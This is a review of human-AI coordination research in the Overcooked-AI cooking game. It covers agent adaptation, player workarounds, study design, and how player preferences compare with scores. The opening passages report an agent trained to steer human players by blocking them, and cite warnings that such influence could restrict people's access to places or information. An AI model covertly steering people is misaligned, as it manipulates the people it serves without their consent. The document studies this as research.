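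To the player, this steering would feel much like an ordinary blocking habit, and a rule that counts blocked steps would flag both. But once the player changes course, the steering agent stops blocking, while a self-play agent with a fixed route keeps to it whether or not anyone is in the way. A researcher can check for steering by pairing the agent in turn with a scripted partner that always goes for onions and one that always goes for tomatoes, then comparing where the agent stands.

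Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps for each agent in each kitchen. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, the players didn't know about the double points. Teams with the plate-passing agent averaged 220 points, about 50% more than teams with the next best agent.

Hong and colleagues also compared the first 100 steps of the games with the last 100. Teams earned much more in the last 100, which the researchers take as evidence that the agent influenced the players, since the agent changes its behaviour only when its partner does. But part of that rise would happen anyway, because the pots are empty at the start. In the invented kitchen above, a team that delivers a soup every 40 steps makes two deliveries in the first 100 steps and three in the last 100, even if no one learns anything.

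The control experiment is more convincing. The agents from the tomato experiment played with a scripted partner that always picked up onions and couldn't be influenced. All the agents scored about the same, so the steering agent's advantage with people seems to have come from getting them to change their behavior.

In this game, the players earned more points because the agent steered them. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong goal could steer people into doing worse. Micah Carroll, first author of the 2019 study, told Science News Explores that an agent that blocks someone's path in a cooking game does little harm, but one that blocked people's access to places or information could be dangerous, even if it was trying to help. Carroll added that people don't yet have good ways to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. For example, a player might accept an agent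 arguing for tomatoes but not standing in front of the onions.

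## Telling the player's learning from the agent's

A team that delivers three soups in its first round and five in its eighth has improved, but the score doesn't show why. The player may have got better at the game or learned the agent's habits, or the agent may have adjusted to the player. Only learning the agent's habits involves workarounds, so a researcher measuring workarounds has to remove the effects of the other two from the score.

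### What a rising score can show

General practice alone can raise scores within a short session. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, 80 people played a series of one-minute games, each with a different kind of agent, in random order. Their scores rose with the number of games. One minute was too short for the player or the agent to learn the other's habits, so the players must have got better at the game, or at playing with agents in general. About half of them (49.5%) described themselves as new to Overcooked, so they had plenty of room to improve.

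A flat performance curve is also ambiguous, because a strong agent can mask what the player learns. McDonald and Gonzalez suspected that the agent in their study had this effect.

Shih and colleagues tested agents that do change between games. Their main agent describes each partner with a short list of numbers, which it combines with the state of the kitchen to get the probability of each action. The list starts random for a new partner, and after each game the agent adjusts it to better fit the partner's moves. One network models both cooks, so this adjustment also changes the agent's own play.

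Fifty people each played two 40-second games in Counter Circuit with each of five such agents. The paper labels the first score "before adapt" and the second "after adapt". The main agent reached 26 points in the second game, and only one other agent reached 20. These labels imply that the whole change came from the agent, but the player had also practised in between. If players met the five agents in the same order both times, they had five more games of practice in the same kitchen before their second game with each agent than before their first. Testing a frozen copy of the agent on the same schedule would have shown how much that practice changed the score.

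Comparing the five agents is safer, because practice should help with all of them about equally. But the agent with the highest second score could simply have been better from the start.

Shih and colleagues also paired the agents with clones of human players. The clones can't learn, so any gain comes from the agent. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, the main agent's score rose from 21 to 24 points, and another agent's fell from 23 to 21. Each average is uncertain by about 2 points, so the agents' learning made little difference in this test.

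### Wiping the memory and changing the partner

Two extra test rounds can separate the three parts of a gain. In one, the player plays with the same agent after its memory of earlier rounds has been wiped. In the other, the player plays with an unfamiliar agent of equal strength, also with an empty memory. The numbers below are invented.

| When | Player | Agent | Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | New | Memory empty | 3.0 |
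| After eight rounds | Experienced | Memory of earlier rounds | 5.0 |
| Memory-wipe test | Experienced | Same agent, memory empty | 4.2 |
| Partner-swap test | Experienced | Unfamiliar agent, memory empty | 3.6 |

The team gained 2.0 soups, which divide as follows:

- **The agent's memory:** 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8 soups, or 40% of the gain. Only the agent's record of the player has gone.
- **The player's knowledge of this agent:** 4.2 − 3.6 = 0.6 soups, or 30%. Neither agent remembers anything, but the player knows the habits of only one of them.
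- **The player's general skill:** 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6 soups, or 30%. Nobody in either round knows their partner, but the player has had eight rounds of practice.

Looking only at the first and last scores, a researcher could credit the agent with 2.0 soups when its memory was worth 0.8.

The last step assumes the two agents are of "equal strength", meaning that new players would score about 3.0 with the unfamiliar agent too. Checking this takes a separate group of beginners. Players also carry workarounds from one agent to the next, so an unfamiliar agent with the same habit makes general skill look larger than it is, and one with the opposite habit makes it look smaller. Using several unfamiliar agents, half with each habit, would balance these errors.

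The 0.8 soups may also include some of the player's learning. Suppose the agent has learned to bring the last onion and the player has learned to wait for it. After the wipe, the agent stops bringing the onion but the player still waits, so the pair loses the benefit of both adjustments. A researcher can check for this by pairing the experienced agent with a new player. If that pair also delivers only 3.0 soups, the agent's memory helps only with the player it learned from.

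An agent starts to refill its memory as soon as it plays, so only the first round after its memory is wiped can separate the player's learning from the agent's. The agent should keep the same colour and the player shouldn't know about the wipe, or the player may start exploring again. Half the players should take the swap test first.

Scores from single rounds are noisy, however. A rule of thumb for comparing two rounds played by the same people is that the number of players needed is n = 8 × (s/d)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences between each player's two scores and d is the average difference to detect. If s is 1.5 soups, detecting a difference of 0.8 soups takes about 28 players, and detecting 0.6 takes 50.

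Wiping a frozen agent's memory should change nothing. If the score drops, the agent was carrying something over between rounds. Researchers can also check the agent without players by running its network on situations from round 8, with and without its memory, and comparing the actions it chooses. If the choices hardly differ, the memory can't explain much of the gain.

### Agents that adjust within an episode

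An agent can also adjust to its partner during a single game. TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, does this by continually estimating its partner's type. Its designers found the types by grouping recorded play. All types start with equal weight. After every step, the agent raises the weights of the types that best predicted the partner's action and lowers the others. It then plays as it learned to play with the highest-weighted type.

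This method adapts slowly when a partner changes style. Suppose there are two types, and for 1,200 steps type A gives the partner's actual move a probability of 0.5 while type B gives it 0.25. Each step doubles the odds in favour of A. If the partner then starts playing like B and the probabilities reverse, each step halves the odds, so they take another 1,200 steps to return to even.

TALENTS avoids this with an algorithm called fixed share, which takes a small part of the total weight after each step and divides it equally among the types:

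new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α / K

Here K is the number of types and α is the share. With two types and an α of 0.01, B's weight never falls below 0.005. In the example, B's weight settles at about 0.01 while the partner plays like A, and exceeds A's weight seven steps after the change.

The paper tested this by replacing a simulated partner with a different one halfway through a 2,400-step game. A version of the agent without sharing did not update its estimate and earned less in the second half. The partners were fixed programs, so the difference came from the agent.

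In tests with new simulated partners, TALENTS had the highest average score in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, where the players had separate jobs, an agent trained directly with the population of partners did better. With people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both comparison agents (p = .003). This doesn't show that adjusting to people caused the lead, because nobody played with the version that lacked sharing. Each person also played with each agent only once, so the study provides no evidence about learning over rounds.

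Ratings of adaptation often come from single games too. After one episode of 200 steps, Zhang and colleagues asked players whether they agreed that "the agent adapted to me". An agent that steps aside at once might earn a high rating without learning anything. Researchers should read such ratings as a measure of how responsive the agent seemed in that game.

### An agent that remembers earlier episodes

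Wang and colleagues built the agent CooT to improve from one episode to the next. Its training data came from 36 partners with different styles, each paired with an agent that had learned the best response to it. Each of the 315,000 training examples gives the network a record of five games by one pair and a separate situation in the kitchen, and the network learns to predict the action that the best-response agent would take in that situation.

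The situation comes from elsewhere in the data, so the network has to use the record to identify what kind of partner it has instead of just continuing the recorded game. During play, the record holds up to five of CooT's own earlier episodes.

The clearest evidence that CooT learns from its record of earlier episodes comes from tests with simulated partners, which can't learn. In Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 29.6 points in the first episode, 39.6 over the first five and 41.1 over the first ten. These figures imply an average of about 42 points in episodes 2 to 5 and about 43 in episodes 6 to 10, so the agent gained about 12 points, or 0.6 soups, within the first five episodes and little more after that. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 21.3 points in the first episode and 21.1 over the first five, so the record made little difference there at first.

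A longer record of past episodes doesn't always help CooT. In Coordination Ring, it scored 33.9 points with one episode, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues think the older episodes had gone out of date because CooT had since changed how it played. The record could go out of date faster with a person, who changes too.

They also had CooT play a few episodes of Coordination Ring with one simulated partner and then suddenly switched it to another. One partner lost points for staying on the same square ("active"), one gained points for it ("still"), and one avoided picking up dishes. The table shows how many episodes CooT took to score as well as it would have without the switch.

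| Pair of partners | First to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Active, still | 6 | 5 |
| Active, dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still, dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

Recovery took 3.7 episodes on average and six at the longest. The slowest recoveries may simply reflect how long it takes to replace the record. If all five episodes in the record came from the old partner, CooT first plays with a record of only the new partner in the sixth episode after the switch.

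This test is limited because every partner was simulated and had a fixed preference. A person will start to adjust when the agent suddenly plays badly, perhaps by copying it. CooT and the person would then be adapting to each other, and CooT could recover sooner or take much longer. A study with people would also need the memory-wipe test to show how much of any recovery came from CooT.

### When players credit the agent with learning

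In the study with people, Wang and colleagues counted the players' comments that mentioned adaptation: nine about CooT, five about HSP, four about MEP and three about BC. They take CooT's higher count as evidence that people noticed it adapting. But 12 of the 21 comments are about agents that were not built to learn from one round to the next. The analysis below is an interpretation of the published comments, and Wang and colleagues don't draw the same conclusions.

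The 36 players wrote 108 comments about BC, MEP and HSP, and credited the agent with adapting in 11% of them. At that rate, CooT would have received four such comments without learning anything. It received nine, so the comments favour CooT, but nearly half of the nine could have come up anyway.

The published count is also imprecise. It includes a comment that HSP's adaptation over time was "not obvious" among the five about that agent, and it leaves out a comment that MEP improved a lot at the end. The last two columns below count only comments that describe an agent learning or improving, and comments that describe it getting worse. Another reader might sort a few of them differently.

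| Agent | Adaptation, published count | Learned or improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| MEP | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| HSP | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| CooT | 9 | 5 | 1 |

On this count, as many players described BC as learning as described CooT. One wrote that BC "acts stupid at first but learns very fast", although BC had no memory to store anything about the player. In the last column, CooT has only one comment that it got worse, against eight for the other three agents. That fits CooT really improving, though the numbers are small.

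MEP and HSP are less clear-cut because both have a memory that builds up during play. Wang and colleagues plot them as "non-adaptive" references in their simulated tests, but don't report whether they cleared this memory between rounds with people. If they didn't, some of the comments about these two agents could describe a real change in their behavior.

There are at least three ways in which an agent that learns nothing between rounds could seem to learn.

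A player may credit the agent with learning when it was the player who changed. One player wrote that BC, HSP and CooT had each discovered that the player liked to put onions on the middle counter. It is more likely that the player got better at putting onions where a partner would use them than that three such different agents all made this discovery.

The agent's play may also have varied by chance. A small difference in timing can lead to a different game, and a player who sees a good last round may conclude that the agent has improved. Chance should produce bad last rounds as well, which would explain why some players thought frozen agents got worse.

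Finally, the agent may have adjusted within each round. Even if MEP or HSP starts every round with an empty memory, it can still respond to what the player does in the first few seconds. A player who has settled into a routine by round 8 gives clearer signals than in round 1, so the same agent responds better. Even BC can respond to an onion on the counter, because the onion is part of the kitchen's state.

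The game logs could help separate the player's learning from the agent's. Suppose a player leaves two onions on the middle counter in round 1 and eight in round 8, and the agent picks up half of them each time. The player sees the agent help four times instead of once, but only the player has changed. If the agent's share rises from half to nearly all, the agent may have changed, or the player may have learned when to leave an onion. Testing the agent on the same recorded situations with and without its memory would show which.

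### Agents trained with partners who adapt

The training methods described earlier give an agent partners that never learn. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap by training agents in levels. Its kitchen has three salad recipes, each needing one ingredient from each player's side, so the players must agree on a recipe without talking.

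1. The level-0 agents are fixed, and each sticks to one way of playing.
2. The level-1 agents train with level-0 partners. They don't know which recipe the partner will make, so they have to adapt to it.
3. The level-2 agent trains with level-1 partners, and so learns to play with someone who is adapting to it.

The agents at each level are frozen before the next level trains with them. They can still respond to a partner during play, but they can't develop private conventions with the agent that is training.

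With eight new simulated partners that adapt, the level-2 agent completed the task in 90% of episodes, against 57.5% for the next best method. In the longer account of this work, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), agents from other methods succeeded in 95% of episodes with fixed partners but only 35% to 56% with partners that adapted. When the researchers retrained the same kinds of agents with adaptive partners, the agents' success rate rose to between 68% and 92%. An agent can therefore do well with new partners in the usual tests and still do badly with one that adapts to it.

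The levels also learned different roles. Level-1 agents waited, choosing a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of episodes. Level-2 agents led, choosing first in 79.6% of episodes. When they did, their level-1 partner took up the same recipe 84% of the time. The baseline agents chose first much less often, and their games with adaptive partners tended to end in deadlock.

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two blocks of five episodes with the level-2 agent and two blocks with PACE, an existing method that also adjusts to its partner. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE. Within a block, the delivery rate rose with the level-2 agent but stayed flat with PACE, a significant difference in slope (p = .008).

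This comparison is better than a single rising curve because the same people played with both agents, so general practice should have helped about equally with each. But the steeper rise could still come from the player's learning or the agent's. Biswas and colleagues credit it to the agent adapting to the person, and players also rated the level-2 agent as more adaptive (4.42 against 2.56). Yet this agent had learned to choose first and let its partner follow. If it did the same with people, the players may have worked around it by learning to watch for its first ingredient and fetch the matching one. Wiping the agent's memory before the last episode of a block would help to show who had learned. If the delivery rate stayed high, the players had probably learned to follow.

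## Comparing what players prefer with what the team scored

In most Overcooked-AI studies with people, players prefer the agent whose teams score highest. The exceptions are more relevant to workarounds, because a player who works around an agent's habit can raise the score without liking the agent any better.

### How researchers measure preference

The most direct way to measure preference is to ask players which of two partners they liked better. Each player in the study by Strouse and colleagues answered this question ten times on a five-point scale, always about partners they had just met. Averaging over players can hide disagreement. If half strongly prefer one agent and half strongly prefer the other, the average is the same as if nobody had a preference.

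Li and colleagues asked players for their preference once, after all ten games, on a seven-point scale where 4 means no preference. They report the average answer as a number that gets closer to 1 the more players favour the researchers' own agent, COLE. Against the MEP agent, the number was 0.68. This seems to be an average rating, not the share of players who chose COLE. If the researchers rescaled the seven points linearly to run from 0 to 1, then 0.68 corresponds to 5.1 on the original scale, a mild preference.

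Yu and colleagues had players rank four agents and then compared the agents two at a time. If N players ranked them, N_A put agent A above agent B and N_B put B above A, then

preference for A over B = N_A/N − N_B/N

The result runs from −1 to 1. Each kitchen had 12 players. If eight of them rank HSP above FCP and four do the opposite, the preference for HSP is 8/12 − 4/12 = 0.33. If players ranked the two at random, a split of 8 to 4 or wider would occur 39% of the time. The split has to reach 10 to 2, a preference of 0.67, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (4%). A preference of 0.33 among all 60 players, a split of 40 to 20, would be much stronger evidence, because a split that wide or wider would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

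Players rate one agent at a time, usually on several questions, such as the separate items on blocking and trust in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. Separate items are useful because a player may trust an agent to fill the pot and still complain that it stands in the way. Players may use the scale differently, so it is safer to compare ratings that the same person gave to different agents.

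### Where score and preference agree

Strouse and colleagues found that teams with the FCP agent delivered the most soup and that players preferred this agent to every other. For each comparison, they report a t value, which is the difference divided by its uncertainty. Values above about 2 usually count as statistically significant.

| FCP compared with | Deliveries (t) | Preference (t) | Preference (p) |
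|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 12.3 | 4.9 | < 0.001 |
| Population-play agent | 8.2 | 2.5 | 0.011 |
| Human-model agent | 7.8 | 2.0 | 0.047 |
| FCP without past checkpoints | 14.4 | 3.0 | 0.003 |

The preferences all point the same way as the scores, but they are much less clear-cut. One reason is that there were fewer preferences than scores, since players gave one preference for every two episodes and only some of those compared the two agents in question. The preference for FCP over the human-model agent would not be significant after a common correction for making four comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

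In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, players sometimes preferred other agents to FCP, although FCP teams delivered about as much soup as the others or more. These are the two kitchens where a counter separates the cooks, so they can't collide. Part of FCP's appeal in the other kitchens may therefore have been that it moved well around people.

The CooT agent also led on both measures. Its teams averaged 63.5 points per round, and 18 of the 36 players named it the best of the four agents, compared with about nine expected by chance. CECP had outscored other methods when paired with unfamiliar agents, and human players also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to interfere.

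McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), who later ran the 20-episode study of Cramped Room, found the same agreement in *Controllable Complementarity* with a method they call behavior shaping. During training, the agent earns the game's reward plus a personal bonus or penalty for three events: putting an onion in a pot, plating a soup and delivering one. The program picks new weights for these events at random in each episode and shows them to the agent, so a single network learns many styles of play, and a person can later set the weights to change how the agent plays. HSP also attaches weights to events, but it uses them to build a pool of partners and hides them from the final agent.

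In the first experiment, 59 people compared this agent, with all its weights at zero, to a self-play agent. Twice in each of the five standard kitchens, they played one 45-second round with each agent and then said which they preferred. Teams with the behavior-shaping agent delivered significantly more soup in four kitchens, and most players preferred it in the same four. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does all three of the rewarded jobs, so changing the weights gave the other cook little useful variety to learn from.

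Players' preferences usually agree with the score, which is unsurprising because the running score is on the screen and several of these studies paid for each soup. A player who says they preferred the second partner may partly mean that the second round went better.

### Where they part

The clearest case with a statistical test comes from Strouse and colleagues, who found that players preferred the human-model agent to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), although teams with the two agents did not differ significantly in deliveries. People stand still a lot, and the human-model agent had trained with a clone that also stood still, while the population-play agent had not encountered this behaviour in training. The human-model agent may therefore have been better at getting around a person who was standing still, though the researchers did not test this.

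Wang and colleagues found larger gaps in Coordination Ring. The table also shows what each agent earned with ten simulated partners, each with its own invented preferences.

| Agent | Points with simulated partners | Points with people | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Times named best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
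| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |

Teams with BC outscored teams with HSP by about half a soup per round, but players rated BC as the worse collaborator. The two agents tied in votes for best agent. Teams with BC and teams with MEP scored almost the same, but players rated MEP 1.4 points higher for collaboration.

BC did badly with simulated partners and earned nearly twice as much with people, while HSP earned about the same with both. This suggests that people made up for BC's weakness by doing more of the work, which a simulated partner with a fixed preference cannot do. One player wrote of BC, "It seems that we are working separately," and another that it seemed "to be playing by itself". If players were making most of the soup, that could explain BC's decent score and poor rating.

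That explanation is plausible but unproven. The simulated partners were awkward in their own ways, so most agents should do better with people. The study also has no scores for people playing alone. A team with BC delivered about two and a half soups per round, and if one person could have delivered as many alone, BC added nothing to the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* includes solo and expert-partner scores, which are useful for this reason.

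The study by Yu and colleagues makes it possible to compare the two measures kitchen by kitchen. These are the average scores with people, taking both starting positions together:

| Kitchen | FCP | MEP | HSP | How players ranked HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 327 | Above the others |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 187 | Below MEP, above FCP |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 157 | Above the others |
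| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 319 | Above the others |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 383 | Above the others |

In Counter Circuit and Many Orders, players preferred the agent that helped them score the most. In Asymmetric Advantages they strongly preferred HSP although the scores were level. The researchers think that teams there had already reached the highest possible scores, in which case the score could no longer separate the agents but the players could. (One HSP figure for this kitchen may be a misprint, since the published table gives HSP and TrajDiv exactly the same mean and standard deviation from the second starting position.)

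In Distant Tomato, players thought HSP was the best partner even though its average score was slightly lower than FCP's. The difference was less than one soup, and individual games varied by three or four soups, so it would be wrong to say that FCP was better. Players who cooked onions scored almost the same with either agent (343.65 points with FCP and 340.3 with HSP).

The players' rankings came from the warm-up, when they were free to try tomatoes and found that every agent except HSP kept putting onions in the pot. In the scored games, many people cooked onions, which any of the agents could help with, so the scores mostly leave out the situation behind the rankings. HSP's lower average may even come from its adapting to the player. Someone who wants tomatoes can cook them with HSP, though it means a long walk. The same person playing with FCP has good reason to give up and cook onions,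 and that team could easily score higher.

### HSP's change of fortune

In its own study, HSP was the favourite in four of the five kitchens. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it had the lowest score and drew the most complaints, though the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Wang and colleagues ran their games with people only in Coordination Ring, the one kitchen where players in the earlier study had ranked MEP above HSP. Players in the later study also ranked MEP above HSP. Based only on the averages over all five kitchens, one would have expected HSP to do much better.

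Wang and colleagues also trained their HSP agent differently, using a tenth of the training steps and 100 parallel games at a time, where Yu and colleagues used 300. Yu and colleagues found that with 50 or 100 parallel games, training became unstable and even broke down in three of their five kitchens. They attributed this to HSP's pool of partners with invented preferences, who behave so differently from one another that the agent needs a large sample of games to learn stably. MEP's pool is less extreme, so the same reduction in parallel games may have hurt HSP more than MEP.

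The tests with simulated partners fit this account. Wang and colleagues trained each agent three times. In Coordination Ring, the standard deviation across training runs was 10 points for HSP and 3.5 for MEP, so the quality of a player's HSP partner could depend a good deal on which run it came from.

The agents that players compared with HSP also changed, from FCP, MEP and TrajDiv in the earlier study to MEP, CooT and BC in the later one. An agent can drop a place in a ranking when a better one is added, even if it plays the same way. HSP's results with people are best read as results for one trained network in one kitchen, compared with a particular set of other agents.

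### Obstruction and effort

Players often complain about agents that get in their way, but this seems to explain only some of their ratings. The FCP results support this explanation, since players' preference for FCP weakened in the two kitchens where partners can't block each other. However, players rated HSP above BC even though more of them complained about being blocked by HSP. Blocking also annoyed Yu and colleagues' players more than anything else in Coordination Ring, where HSP was the only agent that made way. They still ranked MEP first, though with 12 players that ranking could be chance.

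No study in this group has varied obstruction on its own. A researcher could do so by comparing a scripted agent that always steps aside with one that never does. The first would need to work a little more slowly so that both teams score about the same. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the blocking.

Effort is the explanation most closely tied to workarounds. A player who has changed direction, waited outside the corner and taken over the deliveries may feel that they earned the points themselves. BC's low rating is the best evidence for this, but it is indirect.

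In the study by Li and colleagues, however, players had to follow the MEP agent's fixed direction in Coordination Ring and still rated it slightly above COLE for teamwork, contribution and being easy to understand. So an easy workaround may not lower an agent's ratings. But walking the other way round a loop is about as easy as a workaround gets, so the result is weak evidence about players who have to cook whole soups alone.

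An experiment could test directly whether the effort of adapting to an agent makes players like it less. Each player would first cook alone in Coordination Ring to show which way they naturally walk. Half of the players would then get an agent that walks the same way, and the other half one that walks the opposite way. After a few rounds, both groups should score about the same, but only the second group would have had to change direction. If that group rates its agent lower, effort is the likely reason. If it doesn't, players probably forget a small adjustment once it has become routine.

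### Predictability

Li and colleagues attribute the MEP agent's good ratings to its fixed route, which made it predictable and easy to adapt to. They regard these ratings as a misconception because players mistook a fixed routine for good teamwork. This seems only partly right, since players who said they understood the agent's intentions did understand them. They may have been wrong to credit the agent with teamwork, because the players had done the adapting.

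The preference for MEP was also limited to that kitchen. After playing in all five, players favoured COLE over MEP (0.68 for preference, 0.60 for fluency and 0.61 for understanding). Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, ending with Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where COLE's teams scored clearly better. Players may have given these most recent games extra weight.

Predictability has had a better test in the second experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez. It involved 116 people and a single behavior-shaping network that appeared in three forms:

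- With the controllable partner, players chose whether to encourage, discourage or leave neutral two behaviours, putting onions in pots and delivering dishes. The screen showed these settings during the round.
- The fixed partner had settings that the program picked at random. Players could see them but not change them.
- The hidden partner also had random settings, but players were told nothing about them.

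Each person played in two kitchens. In each, they played three rounds with each partner, then chose one partner for a tenth round. After every round, they rated on a 21-point scale how much they agreed that the partner was predictable, effective and enjoyable. The researchers estimated how much each condition changed these ratings, controlling for the score, the kitchen and the settings.

| Change | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
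|---|---|---|---|
| Player sees the settings (fixed, compared with hidden) | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Player chooses the settings (controllable, compared with hidden) | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Team delivers one more soup | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

The 0.39 and 0.18 in the first row are too small to tell apart from zero. Players who could see the settings found the partner much more predictable, but they didn't enjoy it noticeably more or think it was a better teammate.

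The fixed partner is the closest thing in this experiment to an agent with a known habit, because the player knows, for example, that it tends to deliver and has to work with that. If the result carries over, learning an agent's habits should help players plan and perhaps score, but it won't by itself make them like the agent. The comparison is imperfect because these players read about the habit on the screen, while someone who worked it out over several rounds may find that satisfying.

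### A sense of control

The same experiment gives the strongest evidence for any of these explanations. With the score held constant, players found the controllable partner more effective and more enjoyable than the hidden one. Being able to choose the settings raised enjoyment by 1.39 steps and one more soup raised it by 1.23, so by a rough conversion, control was worth slightly more than one extra soup per round. After adjusting for the scores, the researchers also estimated that most players in every kitchen would pick the controllable partner for the tenth round.

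Players rated the controllable partner as more effective (+0.94) and more enjoyable (+0.83) than the fixed one, although it was no more predictable (a difference of 0.01). So control has an effect that predictability doesn't explain.

Players also rated how closely the partner followed its settings. Each step up that scale added 0.57 to enjoyment when the partner was fixed and 0.73 when the player had chosen its settings. People seem to mind more when an agent ignores their own instructions than when it departs from a description somebody else wrote.

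A player who chooses the settings gets both a partner that fits their plan and the feeling of having chosen. The analysis accounts for which settings were in force, but not for whether the player wanted them, so it can't separate these two effects. To separate them, a researcher could add a condition that asks players which settings they want, then gives some of them a partner with those settings while telling them the program picked it. If they liked that partner as much as one they had openly set, the fit would matter and the act of choosing would not.

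In the tenth round, players in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room tended to choose settings that encouraged one behaviour and discouraged the other, even though other settings had scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people will give up points for a more predictable partner. Players may also have liked having a clear job of their own. The pattern did not appear in Forced Coordination, where the agent has to do everything on its side and nearly everyone encouraged both behaviours, and it was mixed in Counter Circuit.

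An agent that only fills pots can annoy a player who wanted to fill them, while another player would have ordered it to do exactly that. Players of ordinary Overcooked-AI can't give orders, so they can only change their own play. A workaround may therefore improve their score without giving them the control that made partners more enjoyable in this experiment. That would explain why some predictable agents with decent scores get poor ratings, but nobody has yet measured control and workarounds in the same study.

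### What the score leaves out when cooks work side by side

Points alone can't distinguish cooks who work separately from cooks who rely on each other. The measure in *Who is Helping Whom?* does so by searching the log for an earlier action a by one cook and a later action b by the other that meet this condition:

add(a) ⊆ pre(b)

Here add(a) is the list of facts that a makes true, such as "onion on counter", and pre(b) is the list of facts that must be true before b can happen.

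Some handovers are useless, so the researchers count one as constructive only if the object ends up in the finished result, such as an onion in a soup that the team serves. The handover also doesn't count if the object is passed back, for example if the agent takes the onion and then returns it.

They also count offers, which they call triggers. Putting an onion where the other cook could collect it counts as an offer even if nobody takes it. The share of offers that the agent ignores shows how it treats a partner who is trying to cooperate.

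The invented teams below all deliver three soups in Counter Circuit, for 60 points each. Apart from the onions mentioned, each cook works alone.

| What the cooks do | Points | Constructive handovers | Offers the agent ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cook makes whole soups alone | 60 | 0 | None made |
| The player puts nine onions on the middle counter, and the agent takes them all, cooks and serves | 60 | 9 | 0 of 9 |
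| The player puts down four onions, the agent takes one, and the player picks the other three up again and carries them round | 60 | 1 | 3 of 4 |

The three teams scored the same, but the third player tried to cooperate, failed three times out of four and made up for it by walking. Researchers who looked only at the scores would miss this and credit the agent with a result that the player had saved.

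The researchers tested FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE agents. In their designers' own studies, three of the four had earned high scores and good ratings with human players. Teams with any of the four still showed little constructive dependence, and the agents often failed to adapt to partners who were trying to cooperate. The problem was worst in kitchens like Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything. In Forced Coordination, a team that doesn't pass things across the counter scores nothing, so the score already shows whether the team cooperates.

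In preliminary experiments, the researchers also added the measure to the agents' training. Constructive handovers increased and the score did not fall. This suggests the agents could have cooperated more but had never needed to.

The measure tracks objects, so it misses habits such as stepping aside for a partner in Coordination Ring. A pair who move around each other all game without colliding can get the same zero as a pair who work in separate corners. The measure also doesn't show whether players mind working independently. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, one player liked partners that kept to a role and another disliked partners that worked independently, so a zero might have suited the first and annoyed the second.

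The ratings and counts are therefore most useful when compared for each player. Wang and colleagues recorded every game in their study, so they could count how many of each player's onions BC left on the middle counter. If the players who rated BC lowest on collaboration were the ones whose onions it left there, that would explain much of the gap between BC's score and its rating.
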